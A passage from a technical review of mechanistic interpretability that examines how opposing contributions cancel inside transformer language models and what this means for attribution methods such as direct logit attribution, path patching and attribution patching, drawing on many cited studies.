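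Ranking components by absolute size works less well because it also selects large negative contributors, and removing those can raise the token's logit. Removing 64 components lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.5 times the average change in other logits under the signed ranking, and by 3.2 times under the absolute ranking.

The reverse test keeps a few components at one position and sets every other neuron and channel there to zero, while the rest of the text is processed normally. A search found sets with a median size of eight that still produced the same token. Eight random components did so on none of the 115 predictions where the search succeeded, and the eight largest contributors did so on only 7%. These figures exclude the 12% of predictions that the token's embedding produces alone. The search uses the known answer at every step, so it shows that small sufficient sets exist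 but doesn't provide a way to predict them. The sets are not unique. When Oskin restarted the search from random components, a fifth of the new sets shared no members with the original ones.

Forecasting a logit requires a different test, which compares the summed contributions of the removed components with the drop in the logit after their removal. The drop was 42% of the sum for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64, so subtracting contributions would have overstated the drop by about a factor of two. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair. Halving the sum looks like a reasonable rough correction for this model, but the three figures don't show how much individual predictions differ from it.

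Two further checks give reasons not to read too much into direct contributions. The later half of the layers gets about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing its top 16 components changed only slightly more predictions (32%, compared with 29% for the earlier half). The final normalisation can also make raw logits misleading after a removal. In the released GPT-2, the raw logit and the margin gave different directions for the effect in 39% of cases at the median number of removals, compared with 3% in Oskin's own model. Oskin therefore recommends measuring damage by the margin.

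### Twelve models from other developers

Oskin repeated the measurements on twelve models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives medians for five of them. The last two columns show the number of top components whose removal changes the prediction and the size of the smallest set of components the search found that still produces it.

| Model | Components | 90% of net | 90% of gross | Removal changes prediction | Enough to produce it |
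|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 46,080 | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT, 125M | 46,080 | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 206,336 | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 630,784 | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 589,824 | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

The net count grows much more slowly than the model, so its share of all components falls from 0.18% in GPT-2 to 0.03% in the largest Qwen model. This doesn't make large models easier to forecast, because reaching 90% of the gross still takes a third of all components in both 7-billion-parameter models. The very small sufficient sets also come from an incomplete sample, since the search succeeded on 47 of 60 predictions for Mistral and 32 of 60 for Qwen.

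OPT's gross count is about 106 times its net count, while the ratios for the other eleven models range from 264 to 1,102. Oskin concludes that OPT has by far the least cancellation. This may be right, but the ratio does not directly measure cancellation. OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs exactly zero for every negative input, so fewer neurons contribute anything. That lowers the gross count even if the opposing mass is just as large relative to the net.

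### Is the opposing mass a rival circuit?

The opposing mass could come from components that specialise in suppressing a particular token. If so, a forecaster would want to find those components and track them separately. Oskin looked for them in six models, using a hundred pairs of text positions for each model. Both positions in a pair follow the same four tokens, but the model confidently predicts some token X at one and a different token at the other. If a circuit suppresses X, the negative contributions to X should be unusual at the position where the model predicts the other token.

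The negative contributions to X were not unusual. In GPT-2, they had 0.86 times the mass of the positive ones, compared with 0.88 for another plausible token at the same position and 1.01 for a random token. 24% of the model's components accounted for 90% of the negative mass, and the share was 23% after Oskin shuffled the signs at random. Removing the eight components with the most negative contributions to X raised its logit by 1.6. Doing the same for the other plausible token, using its own eight most negative components, raised its logit by 1.8. Results in the other five models were similar. X usually lost because the winner had more support. The net contribution to X was still positive on at least 95% of pairs.

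This is good evidence that most of the opposing mass isn't specific to any particular token. It doesn't rule out specialised suppression on some prompts, because medians over a hundred pairs of ordinary text could easily miss heads like GPT-2's two negative name movers.

### What dividing by the net leaves out

The statement that 53 components carry 90% of a prediction can be misread, because the 90% is a share of the net, not of all the positive contributions. If the opposing mass is 20 times the net, the positive contributions total 21 times the net, and 90% of the net is only about 4% of that total. The other 46,027 components still contribute about +20.1 and −20 times the net. They are left out of the net count because they add up to only about 0.1 times the net on this run.

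Whether a forecaster can ignore the opposing contributions on the next prompt depends on whether they change together. If 20,000 equal opposing contributions each vary independently by 5%, the net varies by only 0.7%. If they all grow by 5% while the positive side stays the same, the net falls to zero. The count of 53 doesn't show which case applies.

The ratios in the rival-circuit test show how sensitive the net is to small changes in cancellation. In Oskin's main model, the ratio of negative to positive mass was 0.96 for the losing token and 0.97 for the other plausible token. These ratios are effectively equal when looking for a suppression circuit, but the first leaves a net of 4% of the positive mass and the second leaves 3%, which is a quarter less.

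Of the paper's other measurements, the most useful for judging whether the opposing mass shifts splits each component's activation into its average over text positions and its deviation from that average. The average part accounts for about three quarters of the mass on both sides in the main model, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the tested Gemma and Qwen models. For a fixed target token, this part is nearly constant apart from the final normalisation, so it adds to the cancellation factor without adding much uncertainty. In an extreme case, four attention channels in one retrained copy of the main model wrote almost exactly the same large values at every position and dominated the signed sum, and the net count fell to one or two. After Oskin subtracted each component's average, the count was 94.

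In the main model, the remaining quarter of the opposing mass can vary. If the median ratio of 20 applies, that quarter is still five times the net. In the Gemma and Qwen models, most of the mass varies with the text.

A second test keeps the components that make up 90% of the net and replaces the outputs of all the others. The model still made the same prediction 33% of the time when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were each component's average output, and 3% when they were outputs from another text. Oskin points out that using zeros inflates the result because it removes the opposing mass, which can leave the token's logit higher than in the intact model. The other two replacements restore a background of contributions, but not the one from this prompt, so the background evidently isn't interchangeable between prompts. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the opposing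 mass, because it also replaces positive contributions and the kept components respond to the change.

None of these figures directly measures whether the two sides rise and fall together, and a large opposing mass can occur whether or not they do. To find out, one would record $P$ and $M$ on many prompts with the same kind of target and measure their correlation. If each side has a standard deviation of 2 logits, the net has a standard deviation of 2.83 logits when the sides are uncorrelated and 0.89 logits when their correlation is 0.9.

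### How grouping hides signs

Because opposite contributions cancel unseen inside a group, the cancellation factor stays the same or falls as the units get coarser.

The forbidden-word figures from *Semantic Gravity Wells* are about as coarse as such breakdowns get, with one number for attention and one for the feed-forward network. They are average contributions to the word's logit in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts where the model would otherwise give the word with a probability of at least 0.8:

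| Outcome | Prompts | Feed-forward | Attention | Sum | Cancellation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoids the word | 465 | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 | 1.3 |
| Model gives the word | 438 | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.7 | 1.1 |

The last column shows very little cancellation between attention and the feed-forward network in this layer, but it leaves out any cancellation among the 18,944 neurons summed in the feed-forward figure. In a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, Oskin needed more than 210,000 neurons and channels to reach 90% of the gross, so there is probably far more opposition inside the feed-forward network than between it and attention. Averaging over prompts can also hide cancellation, since an average of −1.2 for attention could include many prompts on which attention raised the word's logit.

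Coarse figures are still useful for comparing outcomes. The two sums differ by 3.2 logits, and 2.8 of that comes from the feed-forward network, so looking only at attention, which opposes the word, would miss most of the difference. An intervention partly supports this. On a sample of 250 prompts covering all levels of baseline probability, replacing any one layer's attention output with its value from a run without the ban changed the word's probability by at most 0.10 on average. Replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer raised it by 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed. Even so, the table can't be used as a forecast, because it sorts the prompts by what the model went on to do.

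A finer analysis could show which heads and neurons are responsible. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a suitable design for a related problem, completing sentences like "Madrid is not the capital of". It ranks neurons by a signed estimate of how much each moves the model's preference from "Spain" to another country, then intervenes on the selected neurons to measure their actual effect. The main analysis uses the top five heads and the top 256 neurons. The researchers choose these on training examples and keep them fixed for validation, so the choice can't be fitted to the test prompts. For comparison, they intervene on five random sets with the same number of components in each layer.

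### Removing heads with negative scores

If opposing contributions were unimportant, removing the most negative components should do little. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* reports a result consistent with this, for models that answer a question from one relevant passage in a long text. It scores each head, and in all six models a few heads have large positive scores while most are close to zero. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 most negative heads left it near its original value, as did disabling 50 random heads. Disabling the most negative heads had similarly little effect in the other five models.

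A head's score is its contribution to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus its contribution from an equal length of the surrounding text. A head can therefore have a negative score even if it favours the answer. For example, a head that adds 1 logit from the passage and 2 from the surrounding text scores −1. The researchers interpret negative scores as a sign that a head draws mainly on other parts of the text.

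The experiment therefore shows that these heads are not needed for finding the passage, but it does not show what would happen without the opposing mass. The overlap score is too coarse to settle that because it depends only on the words the model produces, and a margin could fall from 6 logits to 2 without changing the answer. The method of disabling heads is also mild. It makes each head spread its attention roughly evenly over the text, so the head still adds an output to the residual stream.

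## Telling chance cancellation from built-in opposition

Contributions can cancel by chance, when thousands of components act independently and some happen to push against the total. Cancellation can also be built in, when one component reads another's output and writes part of it back with the opposite sign. Both can produce the same list of contributions on a single prompt, but they lead to very different forecasts for the next prompt.

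Suppose one head, the writer, adds 5 logits to a margin on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Another head, the opponent, contributes −4 on average. In the linked case, the opponent contributes −0.8 times whatever the writer added, plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the chance case, the opponent has the same average and standard deviation (1.68 logits) but varies independently of the writer. The last column assumes a normal distribution.

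| | Standard deviation of the net | Prompts on which the net has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance opposition | 2.61 | 35% |
| Linked opposition | 0.64 | 6% |
| Linked opponent, held at its average | 2.00 | 31% |

Because the opponent follows the writer, the pair's net varies less than either member does alone. If something stops the opponent from following, the net varies as much as the writer does alone. Chance opposition doesn't depend on one member following another. With 1,000 independent pairs, each a thousandth of the size, averaging would reduce the 2.61 in the first row to 0.08.

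### Two tests

One test compares the measured opposition with a null model, which estimates how much opposition independent outputs would produce. A good null model keeps each component's own behaviour and removes only the connection between components, for example by pairing one component's output on one text with another component's output on a different text. Any opposition that remains after this shuffling comes from the components' average outputs, which add no uncertainty, or from chance.

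In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Ahn and Yu (2026) built a null model for the inside of an MLP. Each neuron has a reader, the direction in the residual stream that raises its activation, and a writer, the vector it adds. If the two point in roughly opposite directions, the neuron's output opposes the input that activated it. At the start of training, when the weights are random, about half of all neurons do this. In three trained models with 405 million parameters, the share was 83.2%, and it was 98.5% among the sixteen most strongly coupled neurons in each layer.

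For the null model, the researchers randomly re-paired the same readers and writers 999 times. They scored each model and its re-pairings for symmetry, the extent to which a push along one direction moves the output along a second by as much as a push along the second moves it along the first. Every trained model scored higher than all of its re-pairings, whereas untrained models scored within the range of theirs. Training had therefore matched particular writers to particular readers.

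Rejecting a null model shows that outputs depend on each other, but not why. Two opposing components could both be responding to the same property of the text, as in the earlier example of two opposed groups of 72 heads. The other test therefore removes the supposed source from the opposing component's input and leaves everything else unchanged. If the opposition disappears, that component was responding to the source. If the opposition remains, the forecaster should look for a shared cause.

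### Erasing heads in a four-layer model

An early example that passes the link-cutting test comes from GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for components that delete what earlier ones wrote, which would free space in the stream. They measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$ by the projection ratio

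$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that $a$ contains all of $b$, and a component whose output has a ratio of −1 cancels $b$ completely.

On 300 random text samples, nearly all of the output of head 0.2 stayed in the stream until the attention stage of layer 2 (the third layer), where the median share remaining dropped to 12%. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7% of what head 0.2 had written. They removed less than 70% in a quarter of cases and more than 113% in another quarter.

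The researchers then subtracted head 0.2's output from the vectors that the six heads copy from, without changing where those heads attend. This raised the ratio after the layer's attention stage from 0.12 to 0.91 and brought the median for each of the six heads close to zero. Janiak and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the erasure depends on this direct route.

They also computed contributions to the margin between the model's top two predictions. Head 0.2's contribution had a correlation of −0.702 with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that came from reading head 0.2's output, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613. These figures imply that the sum of the two contributions has 0.73 times the standard deviation of head 0.2's contribution. If the two were independent, with their standard deviations unchanged, the factor would be 1.33.

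That correlation combines margins between many different pairs of tokens, which may exaggerate how much the heads respond to the text. Even two constant, opposite vectors would show a negative correlation, because each pair's margin measures them along a different direction. Head 0.2 seems nearly constant in some directions. On four prompts where it appeared to favour the model's answer, such as "bottom" after "either on the top or on the", feeding the head unrelated text left its attributed contribution unchanged. For a fixed pair of tokens like these, the writer and its erasers would therefore add very little uncertainty. The result comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that such links exist but not how common they are.

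### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The erasing heads depend on the writer for what they copy. An opponent can also depend on earlier components for where it attends. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found this in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object task. They describe its behaviour in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
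2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support both the attention and the suppression. Given an input representing the prediction of a single token, the head attended most strongly to that token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell the most. On real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases with strong attention.

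To measure how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain, McDougall and colleagues kept only its output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' own logits. This version reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's probabilities, on a scale where mean-ablating that direct effect counts as 0%.

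The researchers propose that the head improves calibration, the match between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. Earlier components may be too confident that a word will recur, and the head corrects them. Half of the head's benefit to the model came from 5% of predictions. In a sample of those predictions, 80% fitted the three steps. The sample contains only predictions that the head improved, so it can't show how often the head does harm. The researchers don't explain why training produces such heads.

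A forecaster can use this account to predict which token head 10.7 will oppose, and that the opposition will grow as earlier components become more confident in a repeated word. The size is harder to predict, because the account does not specify exactly when or how strongly the head acts. On the indirect object task, McDougall and colleagues report that the name movers entirely control the negative heads, so there the two groups form a linked pair. (The link also makes the negative heads respond when somebody ablates the name movers.)

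### Do layers correct each other?

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader claim about whole layers. It reports the cosine similarity between the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity averaged roughly −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). GPT-2 and Phi did not show this opposition. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other.

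Two outputs with a cosine of −0.2 cancel only a little. If they have equal length, their sum is only 11% shorter than if they were perpendicular. The cosine is computed over all directions in the stream, so their effects on a particular margin may cancel much more or much less.

The researchers compared a cosine of −0.1, their threshold for calling a pair of outputs a correction, with two null models:

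- **Random vectors.** In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions. Independent random vectors of that size have an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so −0.1 is more than six standard deviations away.
- **Shuffled tokens.** The outputs are real but come from different tokens. Their cosine averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations away.

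The shuffled null is more realistic because real outputs don't vary equally in all directions. In the relevant layers, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variance. The shuffled null's average is also nearly zero, which shows that the layers aren't simply adding constant vectors that point in opposite directions.

Patrawala and colleagues then tested the link by scaling the earlier layer's output in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the scale. When they removed the earlier output, the cosine became positive, most strongly in the early layers. The next layer therefore responds to the earlier layer's output, so the opposition is not due to chance, and a shared cause cannot fully explain it.

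They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, which has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". As evidence, they cite the next layer's response to small pushes along the main directions of the earlier layer's output. It reversed some of these pushes almost completely and amplified others by about half, whereas a uniform reduction would have shrunk them all by the same proportion. They did not test the interpretation itself.

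### The gated-activation explanation

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, argue that most of this opposition has little to do with what the earlier layer added. Their explanation starts with gated MLPs, which most recent models use. A gated neuron multiplies a linear reading of the stream by a gate value, which is a function such as SiLU, $t/(1+e^{-t})$, of another reading $t$. When $t$ is negative, the gate is "closed", but SiLU is slightly below zero rather than exactly zero.

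For example, if a neuron's linear reading is 2, its activation is 1.46 with a gate input of +1 and −0.54 with a gate input of −1. If the neuron's output vector points along the direction it reads, a closed gate (one with negative input) makes the neuron write against that direction. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) had described this reversal for single neurons in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. It could matter for a whole layer because 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token in the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied.

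To test whether the opposition depends on content, the researchers took the part of the next layer's output that lies along the earlier layer's output and split it in two. Co-writing is what the next layer would write in that direction if the earlier output were absent. Damping is how much less it writes there because the earlier output is present. The layers oppose each other when damping exceeds co-writing. The researchers then replaced the earlier output with random vectors of the same length and measured how much the next layer damped them. The table below gives amounts as fractions of the earlier output's length. Its last two columns show the share of the net opposition that would remain if the next layer damped the earlier output only as much as it damps random vectors.

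| Model | Co-writing | Damping | Net | Any random direction | Random vectors resembling the earlier layer's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.257 | 0.502 | −0.245 | 70% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.152 | 0.289 | −0.137 | 69% | 102% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.218 | 0.364 | −0.146 | 55% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.162 | 0.201 | −0.039 | 50% | 155% |

In the six models with clear opposition, 55% to 70% of the opposition would remain if the later layer damped the earlier layer's output only as much as it damps random directions. Another 26% to 41% came from extra damping of the kinds of direction the earlier layer tends to use. That leaves −2% to 12% to be explained by the content of the particular output. In a separate comparison across seven models, the next MLP damped the parts of the earlier output that made predictions worse at 0.98 to 1.02 times the rate for the parts that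 made them better. If the MLP were removing errors, it should have damped the two at different rates.

The evidence is weaker for models with little net opposition. Dam and Gopalakrishnan claim that the opposition is mostly not specific to the earlier output, but the results met the rule they had set in advance for rejecting that claim. In all three of these models that had any opposition to divide, more than half of it exceeded what random directions would give, although two were too close to half to be sure. This is partly because the net opposition is a small difference between two larger numbers. Mistral's layers damp their predecessors' outputs only 11% more than random directions, but that 11% accounts for half of the net opposition. The figures exclude each layer's average output and five dimensions that are large at every token. With these included, the share for random directions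 was similar in five of the six clear cases, and the result for vectors resembling the earlier outputs held in four.

Removing the closed side of the gates gives more direct evidence. The table shows the average cosine between adjacent layers.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.184 | −0.222 |
| Negative gate values set to zero in one MLP at a time | −0.029 | +0.032 |
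| After further training that phased them out | +0.021 | +0.148 |
| After further training without the change | −0.170 | −0.181 |

Phasing out the negative values also made the models worse at predicting text. In Qwen, this doesn't explain the result, because two other changes that hurt prediction as much left the opposition in place.

Closed gates can't explain all of the opposition. GPT-2's neurons have no gates, yet it still damps earlier outputs through active neurons whose writers oppose their readers. Oh and colleagues found the same arrangement in their own ungated models. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained four small models from scratch without the closed side, one still showed opposition. In a public pair of larger models, neither showed opposition, but the one without a closed side came closer to it.

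### What the dispute means for a forecast

Both studies find a built-in link between adjacent layers, so treating the layers as independent would be a mistake. The studies differ on how much a forecaster must know to predict the link's strength. If layers cancel earlier contributions that don't suit the context, the opposition depends on which features do suit it, and an average figure will be inaccurate for prompts where the earlier contributions fit unusually badly. If the damping is mostly generic, one coefficient per layer should be a reasonable approximation on new text. The evidence favours generic damping in the models with clear opposition and is less decisive in the others.

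In either case, the right coefficient for predicting the effect of a change is the damping, not the cosine. If the earlier layer's output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct grows by 10%, the next layer removes about 2.9 of those 10 percentage points, because the damping is 0.289 and co-writing does not depend on the earlier output. Using the net cosine of −0.137 would give a prediction of only 1.4 points. Patrawala and colleagues saw a positive cosine after removing the earlier output because only co-writing remained.

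### How opposition varies with depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and everything already in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. For the rest of the first half it was mostly negative, which suggests that these layers erase more than they reinforce. Around the middle of the model, the similarity switched sharply to positive and the layers' outputs became much smaller relative to the stream, growing again only in the last few layers.

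Other measurements roughly agree. Patrawala and colleagues found the strongest opposition between adjacent layers in the first two thirds of each model, and Oh and colleagues found the most strongly opposed neurons in the middle layers. A contribution from an early layer therefore passes through many layers that may remove part of it, so its direct attribution is probably a less accurate measure of its final effect. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of a model had little effect on what later layers computed. Late contributions should therefore be easier to add up separately, with exceptions such as head 10.7, which is in the second-to-last layer of its model.

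The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from ten mathematics problems. The cosine can also miss some erasure. Csordás and colleagues point out that if a layer deletes one feature and writes a new one, the new feature does not show up in the cosine. The erasing heads of GELU-4L would also be easy to miss with this measure, because they oppose one head's output rather than the whole stream.

### One unit or two

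Once the tests have revealed a link, the simplest approach is to treat the linked components as one unit. The forecaster adds their contributions on each prompt and records the average and variance of the sum, without having to estimate the link's strength. For the writer and its opponent, this gives an average of 1 logit and a standard deviation of 0.64. The approach suits groups with known members, such as the name movers and negative name movers, as long as the model stays intact and the new prompts resemble the old ones.

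If an opposing component responds to the outputs of several others, no single grouping works, so it is better to keep the components separate and estimate their covariances over prompts. Estimating a strong correlation doesn't take a huge sample, since 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.016 for a correlation of −0.7. The covariances also show which components account for the variation, and combining the components into one unit would hide this.

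Neither approach is enough to predict the effect of changing one member of the pair. Suppose each 1-logit increase in the writer's contribution causes the opponent's to fall by 0.8 logits, but some property of the text also tends to raise both contributions. The slope fitted across prompts might then be only −0.5, even though an edit that lowers the writer's contribution by 1 logit would raise the opponent's by 0.8 logits.

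Measuring the coefficient directly requires changing the writer by several known amounts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), using four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict and set their signal to its normal value, a neutral midpoint or its value on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly with the signal, with a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. This ratio may not be typical, because the researchers chose all 81 for their connection to words about truth.

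The lines also predicted responses at intermediate settings not used for fitting, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The responses levelled off beyond full reversal of the signal, so a coefficient from the range before that point would overstate the response to a larger change.

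## Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the margin directly, through what it writes towards the two tokens, and indirectly, through the changes it causes in later components. If the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, patching the component barely moves the margin, even though much of the computation depends on it.

A three-node network is enough to show this. The sender has the value $s=0$ on the original prompt and $s=1$ on an altered prompt. The relay takes $s$ as input and outputs $r$, which is 0 when $s=0$ and −1.9 when $s=1$. The output node computes the margin, $3+2s+r$.

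| What the output node receives | Direct input $s$ | Relay $r$ | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0 | 0 | 3 | |
| New value by the direct route only | 1 | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| New value through the relay only | 0 | −1.9 | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| New value by both routes | 1 | −1.9 | 3.1 | +0.1 |

Ordinary activation patching gives only the last row, the total effect of 0.1, which makes the sender look unimportant. But the cancellation factor of its two routes is 39, so a small change in either route can change the total a lot. If the relay responds 10% less strongly on another prompt, the total effect almost triples to 0.29. Holding the relay at zero raises the total effect to 2.

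### Path patching

Path patching measures the middle two rows in a real model. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect object circuit, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) is the other standard reference. To measure the route from a sender to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every activation.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, so that none of them can respond. Save the value that the receiver computes.
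3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one, and let everything after it respond normally. The change in the margin is the effect of the route.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in step 2, so their "direct" effects include routes that pass through later MLPs. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) excludes those routes. It studies sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 tends to complete with a later year. To measure the direct effect of the MLP in layer 10, it uses a prompt with the year 1701 to change what that MLP sends to the logits, but not what it sends to the attention heads and MLP of layer 11. Two studies can therefore correctly report different direct effects for the same component.

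In the three-node example, the effects of the two routes add up to the total effect because the output node only adds its inputs. If it multiplied them, the effect of one route would depend on whether the other was still in its original state.

### Path contributions that add up

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, define route effects that always add up to the total. They start from a baseline input, such as a blank image, and move it in a straight line to the actual input. At each point, the chain rule splits the output's rate of change among all the paths through the network. A path's contribution is its share, accumulated along the whole line:

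$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L}=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_{i_L}}{\partial A_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial A_{i_1}}{\partial A_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $A_{i_l}$ is the activation of the path's neuron in layer $l$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions of all paths sum to the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline. The contribution of a neuron, or of a connection between two neurons, is the sum of the contributions of the paths that pass through it.

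Their toy example is the function $a+b-ab$. Each input has a direct path to the output and an indirect path through a neuron that computes $ab$. The table uses $a=b=1$ and a baseline of zero, so the output is 1.

| Path | Contribution | Output lost by removing only this path | Output gained by adding only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
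| $b$, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Path patching gives the third column if it starts from the full network and removes paths one at a time, and the fourth if it starts from the baseline and adds them one at a time. Neither column sums to 1, because the product is zero unless both inputs are present. The third column therefore counts the product twice, and the fourth leaves it out. Path contributions split the product equally.

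The two methods agree exactly in linear networks. In the toy example, a path's contribution equals its Shapley value, the average of its patching effect over every combination of other paths that might already be patched. Liu and colleagues note that this equality isn't guaranteed in general. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they found that the contributions of one neuron's 100 strongest paths were close to their patching effects. Patching all of that neuron's positive paths together, or all of its negative ones, also changed the output by about the sum of their contributions.

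Path contributions explain how the output arose from the baseline, but they don't show what happens after a removal. In the table, the contributions of $a$ add up to 0.5, yet setting $a$ to zero leaves the output at 1.

The contributions add up to the same total at every level of detail, so cancellation factors at different levels can be compared. In digit networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, Liu and colleagues divided the contribution of each neuron in the first hidden layer among its 128 connections to the next layer, and separately among its 16,384 paths through the next two layers. The cancellation factor was about three times as large for paths as for connections, with nearly the same result in three networks trained from different random starts. One neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3" because its positive and negative paths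 cancelled. The contributions along those paths were about as large as for other digits where its net contribution was substantial.

The factor of three comes from very small networks without attention, so it shouldn't be applied to a language model. The researchers found something similar in an image-recognition transformer, where paths through two attention heads had positive and negative totals of similar size, so the net effect was small. Analysing a language model neuron by neuron is still impractical. The researchers estimate that one matrix of derivatives between layers would take up 2.5 terabytes for GPT-2 small.

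### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes a lot of compute even without separating routes, because every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates the effect of patching each one from a total of two forward passes and one backward pass.

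The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion. Let $M(a)$ be the margin as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching would make to $a$. The exact effect is

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\text{terms in }\delta^2,\ \delta^3,\dots$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\hat\Delta=\nabla M\cdot\delta$. The forward passes on the two prompts give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

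The gradient combines all the routes from the component to the output, so opposing routes cancel inside it. Suppose the relay in the earlier example computes $r=-1.99s+0.09s^2$, which still gives −1.9 at $s=1$. Its slope at $s=0$ is −1.99, so the gradient of the margin is $2-1.99=0.01$. The estimated total effect is therefore 0.01 instead of the true 0.1, although the estimated indirect effect is off by less than 5%. Missing 0.09 logits is harmless, but if both routes were ten times as strong, the same percentage error would make an effect of 1 logit look like 0.1.

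Kramár and colleagues call such a miss a false negative. They consider it worse than a false positive, which exact patching of the top-ranked components would expose. Their improved method, AtP\*, makes two changes. The first recomputes attention weights exactly before using gradients for the rest of the model, because the gradient is nearly zero when those weights are close to 0 or 1. The second, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero.

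If the sender and relay are in different layers of a twelve-layer model, blocking the relay's layer gives 2, blocking the sender's layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score rises from 0.01 to $2.1/11=0.19$, which is enough to move the sender up the ranking. But it is a poor estimate of the true effect of 0.1, and taking absolute values removes the sign. A forecaster should use the score only to choose components for exact patching.

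To check that cancellation caused the false negatives, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city and its country, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Other routes must have cancelled at least 81% of the first neuron's direct effect and at least 92% of the second's. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation was between indirect routes.

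GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to depend on the prompt. They judged the methods by how well each ranked components and did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the size of the error. They keep one more term of the Taylor expansion, which gives

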